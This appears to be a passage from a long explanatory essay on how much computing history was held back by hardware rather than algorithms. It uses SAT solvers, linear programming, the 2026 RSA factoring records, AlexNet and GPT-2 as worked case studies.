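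The contest can't isolate the effect of clause learning, because Grasp already had it in 1996. Fichte and colleagues ran further tests that give some idea of it, using solvers the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent several periods, all in the same style and without special tricks for particular hardware. On the 1999 machine, his backtracking solver solved 6 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 31. On the 2019 machine, they solved 4 and 98. Backtracking gained nothing from the new hardware until Knuth's program for simplifying problems ran first, which raised its score to 45. Clause learning was already useful on a PC of its own time. On the 1999 machine, Grasp solved 73 problems, while Satz, an actual solver from 1998 without clause learning, solved only 7.

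The later methods would also have been useful in 1999. Glucose solved 106 problems on a machine from that year, 33 more than the best older solver. But the choice of problems may favor the new solvers, because the problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this collection to tune their programs. The test also put the new hardware at a disadvantage, because Fichte and colleagues used only solvers that run on a single processor core, and the 2019 computer had several.

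### Linear programming

*Linear programming* finds the best plan when both the goal and the limits are simple sums. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on a tray of bread and £5 on a tray of cakes. Bread needs one hour in the oven and cakes need two, and the oven is free for eight hours. Every tray uses one sack of flour, and there are five sacks. With x trays of bread and y trays of cakes, the problem is:

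maximise 3x + 5y, where x + 2y ≤ 8, x + y ≤ 5, and x and y are not negative

On a graph, the possible plans form a four-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The corners are no trays, five trays of bread, four of cakes, and two of bread with three of cakes. They earn £0, £15, £20 and £21, so the last is best. The *simplex method*, which dates from 1947, moves from corner to corner in search of a better plan. *Barrier methods*, which became practical in the 1980s, move through the inside of the shape and take fewer steps, but each step needs more computation. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, the problem is a *mixed-integer* one and is usually much harder.

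Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the company that made the commercial solver CPLEX, measured the contribution of software by running successive versions on the same machine. One test was a production-planning model with about 400,000 constraints. The 1988 version of CPLEX solved it in 29.8 days, the 1997 version in an hour and a half, and the 2003 version in about a minute, 43,500 times as fast as the first. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president combined this result with a roughly thousandfold gain in processor speed and reported that the model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988 and took one minute in 2003.

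This model is a bad guide to linear programming in general. It was unusually large, and large models tend to gain the most from newer methods. Its speedup also grew 90-fold in the six years after 1997, so some of the later improvements probably happened to suit its structure. Bixby's averages over many models were much lower. He estimated that from 1988 to 2004, methods made solvers 3,300 times faster and machines made them 1,600 times faster. The speedup from methods was thus twice the speedup from machines, compared with more than 40 times in the famous example.

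Progress in methods then slowed. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the two ends of that period and found that hardware had become about 20 times as fast for this work, while methods had improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer problems. Hardware therefore contributed more than methods in linear programming, but less in mixed-integer programming. At the historical rate of CPU improvement, Bixby's factor of 3,300 equals 27 years of hardware progress, and the later 9-fold gain in linear programming equals little more than seven years.

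Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably understate the progress in methods. New solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones can't finish in any reasonable time. The averages leave these problems out, because there is no speedup to calculate without a finishing time for the old solver.

### How uneven the gains are

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families across computing. Each family consists of the successive algorithms for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, but about 14% had improved so much that hardware progress was small in comparison.

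The results also depended on the size of the problem. The share of families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems with 1,000 items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂ n. The new algorithm is about 100 times as fast with 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast with a million. Anyone who uses such a gain to date when hardware was waiting for a method therefore has to calculate it for the problem sizes that people had on the old machines.

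Sherry and Thompson took their step counts from formulas for the worst case and ignored constant factors. If a programmer makes every step ten times faster, the formula doesn't change, so their survey counts no progress. Their survey also leaves out much of what Bixby measured. The standard forms of the simplex method are fast on most real problems, but in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

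### Known methods without a program

Hardware can wait for a *missing algorithm*, when nobody knows the steps to follow, or for a *missing implementation*, when the steps are public but nobody has written a program that carries them out well on that hardware. A competent team could write the missing program at any time, but the wait may last for decades if the people able to do the work don't expect it to be worth the effort.

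In mixed-integer programming, a useful method was neglected for decades. In 1958 Ralph Gomory published a way to add constraints to a linear program, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Specialists came to consider his cuts too numerically unreliable for real problems. In the mid-1990s Egon Balas and colleagues showed that the cuts worked well if a solver added many at a time. CPLEX's developers included them, along with other neglected ideas from the literature, in a version at the end of the decade, and Bixby measured an average speedup of roughly tenfold from that version alone. The delay was partly due to the need for better linear-programming code, since a solver with cutting planes has to solve many linear programs quickly and accurately.

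Linear programming needed both a suitable algorithm and an implementation before it could make good use of GPUs. A GPU performs thousands of identical operations at once, which suits neural networks well. Each step of the simplex method depends on the one before, so little of the work can run in parallel. Barrier methods spend most of their time solving systems of equations with an irregular pattern of zeros, which GPUs also handle poorly. People mostly kept using CPUs for linear programming for more than a decade after GPUs became easy to program for general purposes.

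*First-order methods* suit GPUs much better. The best known is PDLP, which Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021) described in *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient*. For the bakery, such a method would set a price for each hour of oven time and each sack of flour. If the current plan uses more of something than the bakery has, its price goes up. If a product earns more than its ingredients cost at current prices, the plan makes more of it. The basic method repeats two updates:

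x′ = max(0, x + τ(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = max(0, y + σ(A(2x′ − x) − b))

Here x is the plan, y the prices, c the earnings per tray, A the table of what each tray uses, and b the supplies. The constants τ and σ set the size of the steps. For the bakery, the updates settle on two trays of bread and three of cakes, at £2 for an hour of oven time and £1 for a sack of flour. At those prices, each tray earns exactly the cost of what it uses, which is £2 + £1 for bread and £4 + £1 for cakes. The part of each update that takes the most computation is multiplying a table by a list of numbers, which a GPU can do very quickly.

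The basic method was about ten years old in 2021. Applegate and colleagues made it reliable enough for real problems by rescaling the problems and restarting the updates at well-chosen points. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang published a GPU version in 2023. In 2024 the chip maker Nvidia reported that its own version was faster than a leading CPU solver on 60% of a public set of large problems and slower on the rest. It was more than 10 times as fast on 20% of the set, and 5,000 times as fast on one problem. Nvidia required only moderate accuracy in this comparison, and first-order methods can become slow when users need more.

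### The factoring records of 2026

Factoring is a clearer case of a missing implementation, because the record-breakers of September 2026 used an algorithm that others had used for decades. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge, and they have served as a measure of progress in factoring ever since.

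The algorithm for large numbers is the *number field sieve*. A small example shows the idea behind it. To factor 1,649, we can square numbers just above its square root and take the remainders after dividing by 1,649. 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² have the same remainder. This makes 114 − 80 = 34 likely to share a factor with 1,649. The shared factor is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

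Factoring a large number has three main stages. *Polynomial selection* finds formulas that keep the remainders small. *Sieving* finds billions of remainders, such as 32 and 200, that have only small prime factors. *Linear algebra* then finds a set of these remainders whose product is a square.

RSA-250, an 829-bit number, held the factoring record from February 2020. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), including 2,450 for sieving. The team used CADO-NFS, a free program, on tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

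On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude, as Weis (2026) records in *RSA-896*. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these results, lists the cost of each:

| Number | Bits | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 900 core-years |
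| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which at 895 bits is one bit short of the record.

New mathematics contributed nothing to the September records. A Slovak summary of Lu's technical report, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, describes the same sieve and a heavily optimised CADO-NFS with its most demanding parts moved to GPUs. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Weis likewise used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

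The port to GPUs made the computation much cheaper. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall (*What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. With the 2020 program and processors, that would be about 8,100 core-years. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the old cores. This ratio exaggerates the value of the port, because the GPUs were newer and a GPU costs far more than a core. Lu's own estimate is more useful. He put the practical cost of sieving, which took 3,813 of the 4,900 GPU-days, at about a tenth of the cost with the best public methods.

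A tenfold saving goes only so far in factoring. The standard estimate for the cost of factoring a number N with this sieve is:

cost ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a tenfold cut in the computation needed to factor a number of about 900 bits would allow numbers roughly 80 bits longer to be factored with the same amount of computation. RSA-896 is also about 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260 by the formula. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, so the second record seems to have needed mainly more GPU time and little further gain in efficiency, though the two men may have used different chips.

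Idle machines supplied that time. They made the computations accessible without making them more efficient. At market prices, Lu's computation would have cost about $414,000, and few people would spend that on a challenge number whose prize contest ended long ago. He ran it on spare and fragmented GPU time that Cognition couldn't use for other work. This time wasn't entirely free, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Weis also used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). He had up to 2,048 of them for ten days, while a single GPU would have needed 30 years.

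Part of the jump was overdue. By the formula, RSA-896 takes about 6.7 times as much work as RSA-250. The two factorizations were six and a half years apart, and at the historical rate of CPU improvement, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing after that long. A team with the 2020 budget and program might therefore have come close to 896 bits in 2026 without GPUs or AI agents. This estimate is rough, because CPUs may have improved more slowly in recent years. Still, the gap was probably long partly because of a lack of attempts. Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

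It is harder to say how long suitable GPUs had existed before the port. While the record still stood at 768 bits, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* used a GTX 580, a graphics card from 2010, for one computation-heavy part of the sieve. It left the sieving itself to ordinary processors because that needs a lot of memory. The card had 1.5 gigabytes, whereas data-centre GPUs have offered 80 since about 2020. The machines of 2010 might have had too little memory for a full port, so suitable hardware had probably existed for about six years at most.

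It is also unclear how much the AI agents shortened the wait. Nobody has measured how long skilled programmers would have taken to write the same code, and the algorithm and the original program had both been public throughout. The agents probably mattered most by letting one engineer with spare GPUs attempt work that had little commercial value and would otherwise have needed scarce specialists.

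According to *Is RSA broken?*, the new code also brings 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use, within reach of the largest cloud companies. The paper estimates that factoring one would take about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs. The 2048-bit keys in common use are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, so even a thousandfold better implementation would leave them out of reach.

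New methods of attack appeared the same autumn, separately from the records. In *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, Ferreira (2026) described an attack on RSA without the random padding that software normally adds, and judged it not yet very practical. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computing needed to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. If the saving in factoring can be combined with the GPU port, the five-month estimate for a 1024-bit key is already too high.

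## Could neural networks have succeeded before GPUs?

Neural networks succeeded at a few tasks well before GPUs. By the late 1990s, according to Yann LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), a system he and others had developed at AT&T was reading 10–20% of all bank cheques in the United States. Recognising everyday objects in photographs took much longer. A neural network first won the main contest for that task in 2012, after training on two GPUs, although its basic design and training method were more than twenty years old.

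A 1997 supercomputer was probably fast enough to train the 2012 network in days or weeks. But very few people could use that machine, and nobody had enough labelled photographs.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network that recognises images, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer has one output for each category.

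To adjust the weights during training, a program needs to know how much each one affects the error. *Backpropagation* calculates this for every weight by working backwards from the last layer. Take a network of two neurons in a row, with an input of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 3. The first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1. The backward calculation goes like this:

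- The error rises with the final output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.
- The second weight multiplies a value of 1, so the error rises with that weight at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2.
- The first neuron's output passes through a weight of 3, so its rate is 2 × 3 = 6.
- The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its rate is 6 × 2 = 12.

The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, for example by 0.01 times its rate. The weights become 0.38 and 2.98, the output falls to about 2.26, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.07. Without backpropagation, the program could change one weight at a time and run the network again to see the effect, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs to adjust them all once. Backpropagation takes about as much calculation as two runs, however many weights there are.

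A *convolutional* network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, all over an image. A filter might cover 5 × 5 pixels and have 25 weights. If it learns to detect a vertical edge in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Sharing weights this way means the network has far fewer to learn, though it still has to do a calculation at every position.

This work suits GPUs because the neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can calculate them together. It can also process a batch of images at the same time. The advantage depends on the size of the network and the batch. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 and found that it trained more slowly on a modern data-centre GPU than on his laptop's ordinary processor. The network was tiny and trained on one image at a time, so most of the GPU was probably idle.

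### From backpropagation to AlexNet

Several people discovered backpropagation separately. Schmidhuber (2021) credits Seppo Linnainmaa with the modern form of the method, in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. He credits Paul Werbos with first applying it to neural networks, in a 1982 paper that developed ideas from Werbos's 1974 thesis. Yann LeCun published a version in French in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986.

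LeCun thinks slow hardware was one reason backpropagation took so long to become widely known and used. Until the 1980s, most neural networks used neurons with only two possible outputs, because this avoided multiplication, which was slow. Backpropagation needs neurons whose outputs change smoothly, and in his account these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second. This probably explains why backpropagation had few practical uses before then. Slow hardware doesn't fully explain why so few people knew about the method, since the machines of 1970 could have trained a network of a few neurons as a demonstration.

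Kunihiko Fukushima described a convolutional network in 1979, Alex Waibel trained one with backpropagation to recognise speech sounds in 1987, and LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989.

Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999, for video games. By 2004 GPUs were programmable enough for Oh and Jung to run a neural network on one, with a twentyfold speedup. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported a fourfold speedup for a small convolutional network in 2006. At the end of that year Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for general calculation without treating the problem as graphics.

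In 2009 Raina and colleagues reported GPU speedups of 5 to 15 times (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*). In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used ordinary backpropagation to train deep networks that broke records for reading digits. In 2011 they reported a 60-fold speedup for deep convolutional networks. The speedups aren't directly comparable, because each depends on the processor and program the researchers chose as a baseline.

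Cireşan's network, later nicknamed DanNet, won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. In a traffic sign recognition contest, it misidentified 0.56% of the images, compared with 1.16% for people. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in how much credit DanNet gets, but the dates of its wins show that GPU-trained convolutional networks were already beating other methods on narrower tasks.

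The better-known victory came on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the 2012 winner, AlexNet. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights, and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the GTX 580 in the factoring experiment. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. The team's entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

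AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many weights.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

Karpathy tested how much better a neural network could have been on 1989 hardware. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the original network, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Its 23 training passes through the images took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop.

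He then added later methods one at a time, keeping the earlier changes. He also tried a larger training set. The last column gives the number of mistakes on 2,007 test images:

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as reported in 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| New measure of error | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| New rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
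| Slightly shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| Copy without the new methods | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
| All the new methods | 50,000 | not given | 24 |

The new measure of error cut mistakes on the training images from 45 to zero but did not reduce mistakes on the test images. The network was *overfitting*, or memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Two simple remedies for overfitting produced most of the improvement. Karpathy shifted the images by up to one pixel during training, making the examples more varied. He then added *dropout*, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one neuron. Replacing the neurons' original function with ReLUs made little difference by itself.

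Together, the later methods removed about 60% of the mistakes. They needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 Sun workstation by Karpathy's estimate. The workstation was therefore fast enough to train a much better digit reader than anyone had built for it.

Finding these methods on that machine would have been much harder. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, while a team with one workstation, at 12 days per run, could have tried about 30 versions in a year. Chess programmers with a single old PC would have had the same problem.

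Training on more images would also have been slow. Karpathy points out that a larger training set lengthens training but doesn't slow down the finished network. His run made 100 passes over 50,000 images, so the network processed about 30 times as many examples as in the original run. That much training would have taken the workstation about three months.

The comparison with 1989 is only approximate. The original images are lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST, a later collection, and he had to guess some details of the network that the paper left out. The original images may have been harder, since Le Cun, Boser and colleagues mention in a companion paper that some were ambiguous or even misclassified. Differences of five or ten mistakes between versions could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 82 to 32 is much too large for that.

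Karpathy eventually ran out of improvements. A small transformer, the design used in language models, did worse than the convolutional network. Other recent inventions mainly keep the training of very large networks stable, so they were of little use here. He concluded that getting much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

### AlexNet on a 1997 supercomputer

AlexNet was a far larger job. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates its training compute by counting operations. One run of the network on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add operations. Each of these counts as two FLOP, and backpropagation triples the total:

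1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI checked this estimate against the training time. Two GTX 580 GPUs with a maximum speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed utilisation of 33%, perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two figures agree more closely than the method would lead us to expect, since OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

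The same formula gives about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 1989 digit reader, so training AlexNet took roughly 7.5 million times as much computation. At the speed it achieved in 1989, the Sun workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It achieved 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Dividing AlexNet's compute by this speed gives:

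4.9 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.068 × 10¹² ≈ 455,000 seconds, or about 5.3 days

This is almost exactly the time that the two graphics cards took in 2012.

However, Linpack overstates how fast the machine would have trained a neural network. TOP500 lists a maximum speed of 1.453 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the 7,264 processors in the test, so utilisation was 74%. OpenAI usually assumes 17% utilisation when ordinary processors train neural networks. The completed machine had 9,072 processors and a maximum speed of 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 17% utilisation, it would have needed about 18 days.

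Even training in 18 days would have required keeping all the processors busy. AlexNet adjusted its weights after each batch of 128 images. If each processor had handled one image, only 128 would have been in use, with thousands idle, and training would have taken about ten months even at the Linpack speed per processor. To go faster, programmers would have had to use larger batches or divide the work on each image among dozens of processors. OpenAI dates the use of very large batches to 2016 and 2017.

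ASCI Red had enough memory in total, nearly 600 gigabytes. The training photographs, at the size AlexNet used, would have taken up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed. But each processor's share was only about 66 megabytes, and AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Programmers would have had to split the network across processors, much as Krizhevsky and his co-authors did on a much smaller scale when they divided AlexNet between two GPUs.

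ASCI Red therefore passes the machine test, with some doubt about the programming, but clearly fails the access test. The US Department of Energy bought the machine for $55 million to simulate ageing nuclear weapons without test explosions. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported that Sandia would dedicate it to this work, and described it as unlikely to reach a trillion FLOP/s in more than a very few applications.

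Some unclassified work did run on it. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* describes a simulation of a comet hitting the ocean, which used 1,500 processors for 48 hours. Training AlexNet once at the Linpack speed would have taken about 13 times as many processor-hours. Researchers would also have had to train many more networks to find out which designs and settings worked.

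Ordinary researchers in the 1990s could not have trained AlexNet. LeCun recalls that a typical workstation managed about 10 million FLOP/s. At that speed, training would have taken some 1,500 years, even at perfect utilisation.

University clusters of the mid-2000s are a more realistic possibility. Thompson and colleagues estimate that GPUs in 2012 were more than 35 times as fast as ordinary processors. AlexNet trained for 11 GPU-days (two cards for 5.5 days), so it would have needed at least 385 days on one ordinary processor of 2012. Based on the historical rate of CPU improvement, a 2005 processor was about an eighth as fast for the same price. The job would therefore have taken about 3,100 processor-days in 2005, or a month on 100 processors.

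Communication between processors would have made this slower. A month of training allows about three seconds for each update of the weights. The processors would also have had to exchange 240 megabytes of results for each update, which takes about two seconds in each direction on a standard network connection of the period, so the run might well have taken two or three months. A determined group with a good cluster could still have managed that, so hardware alone probably did not prevent an AlexNet after about 2005.

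### Compute, data, technique or belief

Researchers disagree about which of these four held neural networks back. The answer seems to have changed over time.

Thompson and colleagues emphasise compute, noting that Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks, warned in 1960 that larger ones would overload a digital computer. Over the following decades computers became about 50,000 times faster, by one measure, and the compute used for neural networks grew in proportion. Yet in 2009 Raina and colleagues described deep networks as too slow for large-scale applications. LeCun remembers that in the 1990s training even a simple network to read characters could take weeks.

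Special-purpose chips could have provided speed earlier. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories built ANNA, a chip that ran a convolutional network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. But ANNA stored its weights with only 6-bit precision, which is much better suited to running a finished network than to training one. The group's chips came close to commercial use before its partners and employers chose software on more flexible processors. LeCun says GPUs later succeeded largely because they were cheap, widely available and easy to program.

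For photographs, a lack of data explains the delay at least as well as a lack of computing power. Until shortly before 2012, sets of labelled images usually contained tens of thousands of examples. Fei-Fei Li's Caltech 101 had about 9,000. When she began ImageNet in 2007, she planned to find photographs with Google's image search and pay students to check them, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, reduced the time to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images.

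In 1997 neither Google nor Mechanical Turk existed, and far fewer photographs were online. Understanding AI concludes that LeCun would have lacked the images even with a large enough supercomputer. This is probably right, though finding the photographs would have been harder than paying for labels. Having three people spend five seconds each on every one of 1.2 million photographs would have taken 5,000 hours of work. Checking and rejecting unsuitable photographs would have multiplied the hours, but the work would still have cost far less than $55 million.

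The early success of neural networks at reading handwriting is equally consistent with a shortage of data and a shortage of compute. LeCun says that large datasets existed in the 1990s for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. His networks found commercial use in handwriting recognition, where data was available. But recognizing digits also requires only small images and small networks, so it needed little compute.

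Data alone was not enough either. Competitors in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had the same kind of training set as AlexNet, but the winners used other methods, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

AlexNet used several methods that had been rare or unknown in the 1990s. In one test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a four-layer network with ReLUs learned six times as fast as one with the older type of neuron. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it on ASCI Red with the older neurons would have taken about a month instead of 5.3 days. Without dropout and altered copies of the training images, AlexNet overfitted badly. Its other refinements mattered less. A method for balancing the outputs of neighbouring neurons reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and a new way of summarising those outputs reduced it by 0.3, compared with AlexNet's 8.7-point lead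 over the best earlier published result on the 2010 contest images.

Schmidhuber argues that ReLUs and dropout helped but were unnecessary, because DanNet won its contests without them. He also traces ReLUs to a 1969 paper by Fukushima and identifies a 1990 forerunner of dropout. In his view, the one important task left was to speed up known methods with GPUs. DanNet's wins are good evidence that ReLUs and dropout were unnecessary for the tasks it entered, but weaker evidence about ImageNet, which had many more categories and where overfitting was a severe problem for a network of AlexNet's size.

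These techniques and the large dataset also affected each other, as Thompson and colleagues illustrate with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible variables matter. A simple model that uses exactly those 10 variables reaches a certain accuracy after 15 observations. A flexible model that allows for all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to match it, or 175 with a method that penalizes using too many variables. An expert's model with nine right variables and one wrong one does well with few observations, but the flexible model overtakes it as observations increase.

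Computer vision before 2012 was in a similar position. Researchers designed features by hand for their programs to look for, and with only a few thousand photographs this worked better than letting a network learn them. A large network trained on the photographs available in 1997 would probably have given disappointing results. AlexNet's approach therefore fails the scale test on the ordinary machines and datasets of the time, even though ASCI Red could in principle have trained the network at full size.

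Many researchers wrongly concluded from such disappointments that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult, a common belief that Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in a prologue to a 2017 reprint. Around 2006 and 2007, a method that trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled data revived interest in deep networks. Cireşan's 2010 results showed that this preliminary training was unnecessary.

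Lack of belief also slowed the field more directly. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people had thought he was "completely crazy" to work on neural networks. Shortly before AlexNet, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun says convolutional networks had already set records in detecting pedestrians and in dividing images into objects, and that most vision researchers ignored the results. Li met similar doubts about collecting so many images. But after 2012, almost everyone in computer vision switched to convolutional networks within about two years, helped by the AlexNet team publishing its code.

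A lack of belief in neural networks is a poor explanation for their limited success in the 1990s. LeCun's group believed in them and had a large company's backing, its own chips and a commercial success. Yet when LeCun and others tried networks on larger and more complex images, the results were poor. The shortage of compute and the shortage of labelled photographs would each have been enough to stop them. By the mid-2000s, data was the main obstacle, since a good cluster could probably have handled the training. The main ingredients were all available only after ImageNet's release in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition about three years later. The GTX 580 GPUs used to train it had then been on sale for less than two years.

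### How large was the jump?

AlexNet's victory is often treated as a sudden break in progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tried to measure the break by asking how many years of earlier progress it equalled. The answer depends on how one measures errors:

| Measure of progress | Size of AlexNet's jump |
|---|---|
| Percentage of images mislabelled | 3 years |
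| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three comes close to the ten years it uses as its standard for a large discontinuity.

The estimate is very weak, though. The contest had run only twice before, so the "earlier trend" is just the change from 2010 to 2011. Because that change was small, even a modest gain in 2012 would look like several years of progress. A slightly better winner in 2011 would have reduced the estimate considerably. Results from PASCAL VOC, an image contest that had run since 2005, can't simply be used to extend the ImageNet trend because that contest used different images and tasks.

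Krizhevsky and colleagues note in the reprint that by 2015 the error rate of the best networks had fallen by a further factor of three. At that pace, the gap between AlexNet and the 2012 runner-up equals about a year and a half of progress. Part of the later improvement came from better hardware and larger networks, so AlexNet's win looks more like the start of a period of faster progress than a single leap. In that period, researchers finally put more computing power into a method that could use it.

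## Could large language models have been trained years earlier?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in ordinary text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and language models avoided the kind of shortage that delayed AlexNet, which needed labelled photographs. One published calculation suggests that a supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, and another that the graphics cards of 2012 could have trained something larger than GPT-4. In a third, researchers priced the same large model on the machines of 1946, 2012 and 2026, and concluded that expensive hardware held AI back for most of that time.

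### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. The blogger dynomight compared it with BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-2 took, so dynomight collected four estimates, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. TOP500 (2005) lists BlueGene/L at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s after an expansion that year:

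10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

That speed is a Linpack result, about three-quarters of the machine's theoretical maximum, and most programs ran more slowly. NNSA (2006), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reported 2.07 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a materials simulation. At that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken 56 days. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) mentions a particle physics program that ran at 7.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, almost exactly 25% of the Linpack speed. At 25%, training would have taken 165 days, or between one month and nearly fourteen months across the four compute estimates.

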